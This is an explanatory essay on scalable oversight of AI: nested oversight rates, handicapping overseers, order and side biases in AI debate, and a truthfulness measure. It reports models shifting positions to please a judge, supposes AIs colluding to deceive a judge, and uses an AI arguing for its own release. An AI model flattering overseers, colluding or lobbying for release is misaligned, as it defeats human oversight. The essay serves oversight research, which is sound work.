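Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate and 13.5% in Mafia when the target AI's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. Their estimates are around 10% for the study's other two games, which involve hidden faults in code and a simulated escape. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step. With two steps, for example, each would need a success rate of about 72% to give 51.7%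 overall.

A Debate judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing, whereas Mafia villagers who play at random almost never win. The figures therefore do not show that Debate is nearly four times as safe as Mafia. Both figures are also extrapolations, since the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no two models were 300 points apart.

### Giving the overseer a head start

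Engels and colleagues recommend that designers bias oversight games towards the overseer, so that it has the higher rating when both sides have equal general ability. Such a bias is a fixed handicap. If every point of general ability adds one point in both roles, the target is $D$ points stronger, the overseer has a head start of $h$ points and there are $n$ equal steps, the success rate is

$$p = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - h)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

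The table shows the result for a 400-point gap.

| Head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 600 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

The head start matters much more than the number of steps. Without a head start, adding steps makes the result worse, because the overseer is weaker than its target at every step and has to win more times.

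A head start that works today will keep working only if the remaining gap stays the same. Suppose the AI's general rating rises by $x$ points and the overseer's by $y$. The gap then changes by

$$\alpha_A\,x - \alpha_O\,y$$

where $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_O$ are the slopes for the AI and the overseer. A fixed handicap stays right when this is zero, which happens if, for instance, the slopes are equal and both sides improve at the same rate.

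Human overseers don't improve along with the models, so for them $y$ is close to zero and only the AI's slope matters. Suppose a handicap gives a person an even chance, and the AI then gains 400 points of general ability. The person's chance falls to 9% if the AI's slope is 1, falls to 24% if the slope is one half, and stays at 50% if the slope is zero.

In Mafia both slopes were positive, and the villagers' was steeper. A fixed handicap would therefore become too generous to the villagers if all the players improved equally, while a team whose ability stayed the same would fall behind if its opponents improved. In either case, the tester would have to keep adjusting the handicap.

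Debate is more promising for a fixed handicap, because the debaters' ratings hardly changed as their general ability rose. Engels and colleagues expected this, since better debaters strengthen both sides of the argument. Their evidence comes from 20 questions in each of four datasets. They also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and warn that advanced AI systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. If that happened, a handicap that had worked for years could suddenly fail.

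### Balancing speaking order and sides

A tester has to remove the advantages that the contest's design creates before setting a handicap for a difference in strength. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured two of these advantages in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

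Speaking second is one advantage. When the debaters took turns, the second could answer the first's latest argument and then make a final argument that the first had no chance to rebut. The second debater won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 was much stronger.

The other advantage is defending the side that the judge already prefers. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side 86% of the time when debaters took turns and 84.5% when they wrote simultaneously, regardless of who defended it. In consultancies, the figure was 78%. If these percentages count how often the judge gave its more frequent answer, a judge choosing at random would score between 58% and 64%, so they somewhat overstate the judge's consistency.

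Carro and colleagues take this as a sign of the judge's prior beliefs, but they didn't measure those beliefs, and some positions are easier to defend. The cause matters little when comparing debaters. A position that wins 85% of the time between equal debaters gives an advantage of about 300 Elo points, far more than most differences between the models in the study.

The models also tried to please the judge. The researchers told each model that the judge was a person whose views conflicted with the model's own, then let it choose which position to defend. The models often switched to the position this person would favour, but rarely switched when given no description of the judge. The real judge had no such views, so the experiment tested only which positions the models chose. A tester who lets debaters pick their sides may therefore end up measuring how well they guess the judge's opinion.

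A tester who doesn't balance these advantages may handicap the wrong debater. Suppose speaking second adds 100 rating points and arguing the judge's preferred side adds 300. A debater who is 200 points weaker but always has both advantages will win about 76% of the time. Having each pair debate every question from both sides and in both orders balances the advantages. When debaters take turns, researchers have to rerun the debate to reverse the order, rather than swap the written speeches, because the second speech replies to the first.

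Experimenters who have balanced the order of turns can still give the weaker debater the second turn as a deliberate handicap. They need to measure how much it helps in trials on the same kind of question, because order may matter less when a question has a definite answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) found no significant difference between taking turns and speaking simultaneously on 100 school mathematics problems. But the study measured how much a debate favoured the true answer, so it could miss an order advantage that helped true and false answers equally.

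### Whether telling the truth pays

Even a perfectly balanced contest may reward persuasion regardless of the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure for this, the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one in a separate run. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference $\ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$ is about 0.29. If the difference is zero, the AI gains nothing by telling the truth, and if it is negative, the AI does better by lying.

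A judge that believes whatever the AI says can be highly accurate without overseeing anything, if the AI chooses its own answer and is usually right. In a trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to over 90% of the mathematics problems, so such a judge would have been over 90% accurate. Its agent score difference would be zero, because it would have believed the wrong answer just as readily.

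The main experiment used GPT-4o mini as the judge and a version of the measure that avoids infinite values. This version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so a perfect protocol scores 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and 1.23 for a judge that read one argument from one side. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

The low score for consultancy is surprising because consultancy differs from reading a single argument mainly in letting the judge ask questions, which ought to help. The researchers conclude that the exchange made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also gave the consultant different instructions, telling it that its sole goal was to convince the judge and that the truth of its arguments did not matter. Those instructions, rather than the questions, may have lowered the score. All the scores also depend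 on how well a model lies when told to, which may differ from how it would lie for reasons of its own.

The choice between the two versions of the measure affects which handicap looks best. In the example of an AI that argues for its own release, using the release rates in place of the judge's probabilities gives:

| Handicap in rating points | Safe AIs released | Unsafe AIs released | Logarithmic version | Twice the difference |
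|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 64% | 36% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 800 | 15% | 5% | 1.04 | 0.20 |

The version based on the difference peaks at 400 points, where the judge also makes the most correct decisions. The logarithmic version keeps rising as the handicap grows, because it depends only on the ratio between the two release rates. A tester who relied only on the logarithmic version could keep improving the score by raising the burden of proof until almost no safe AI was released.
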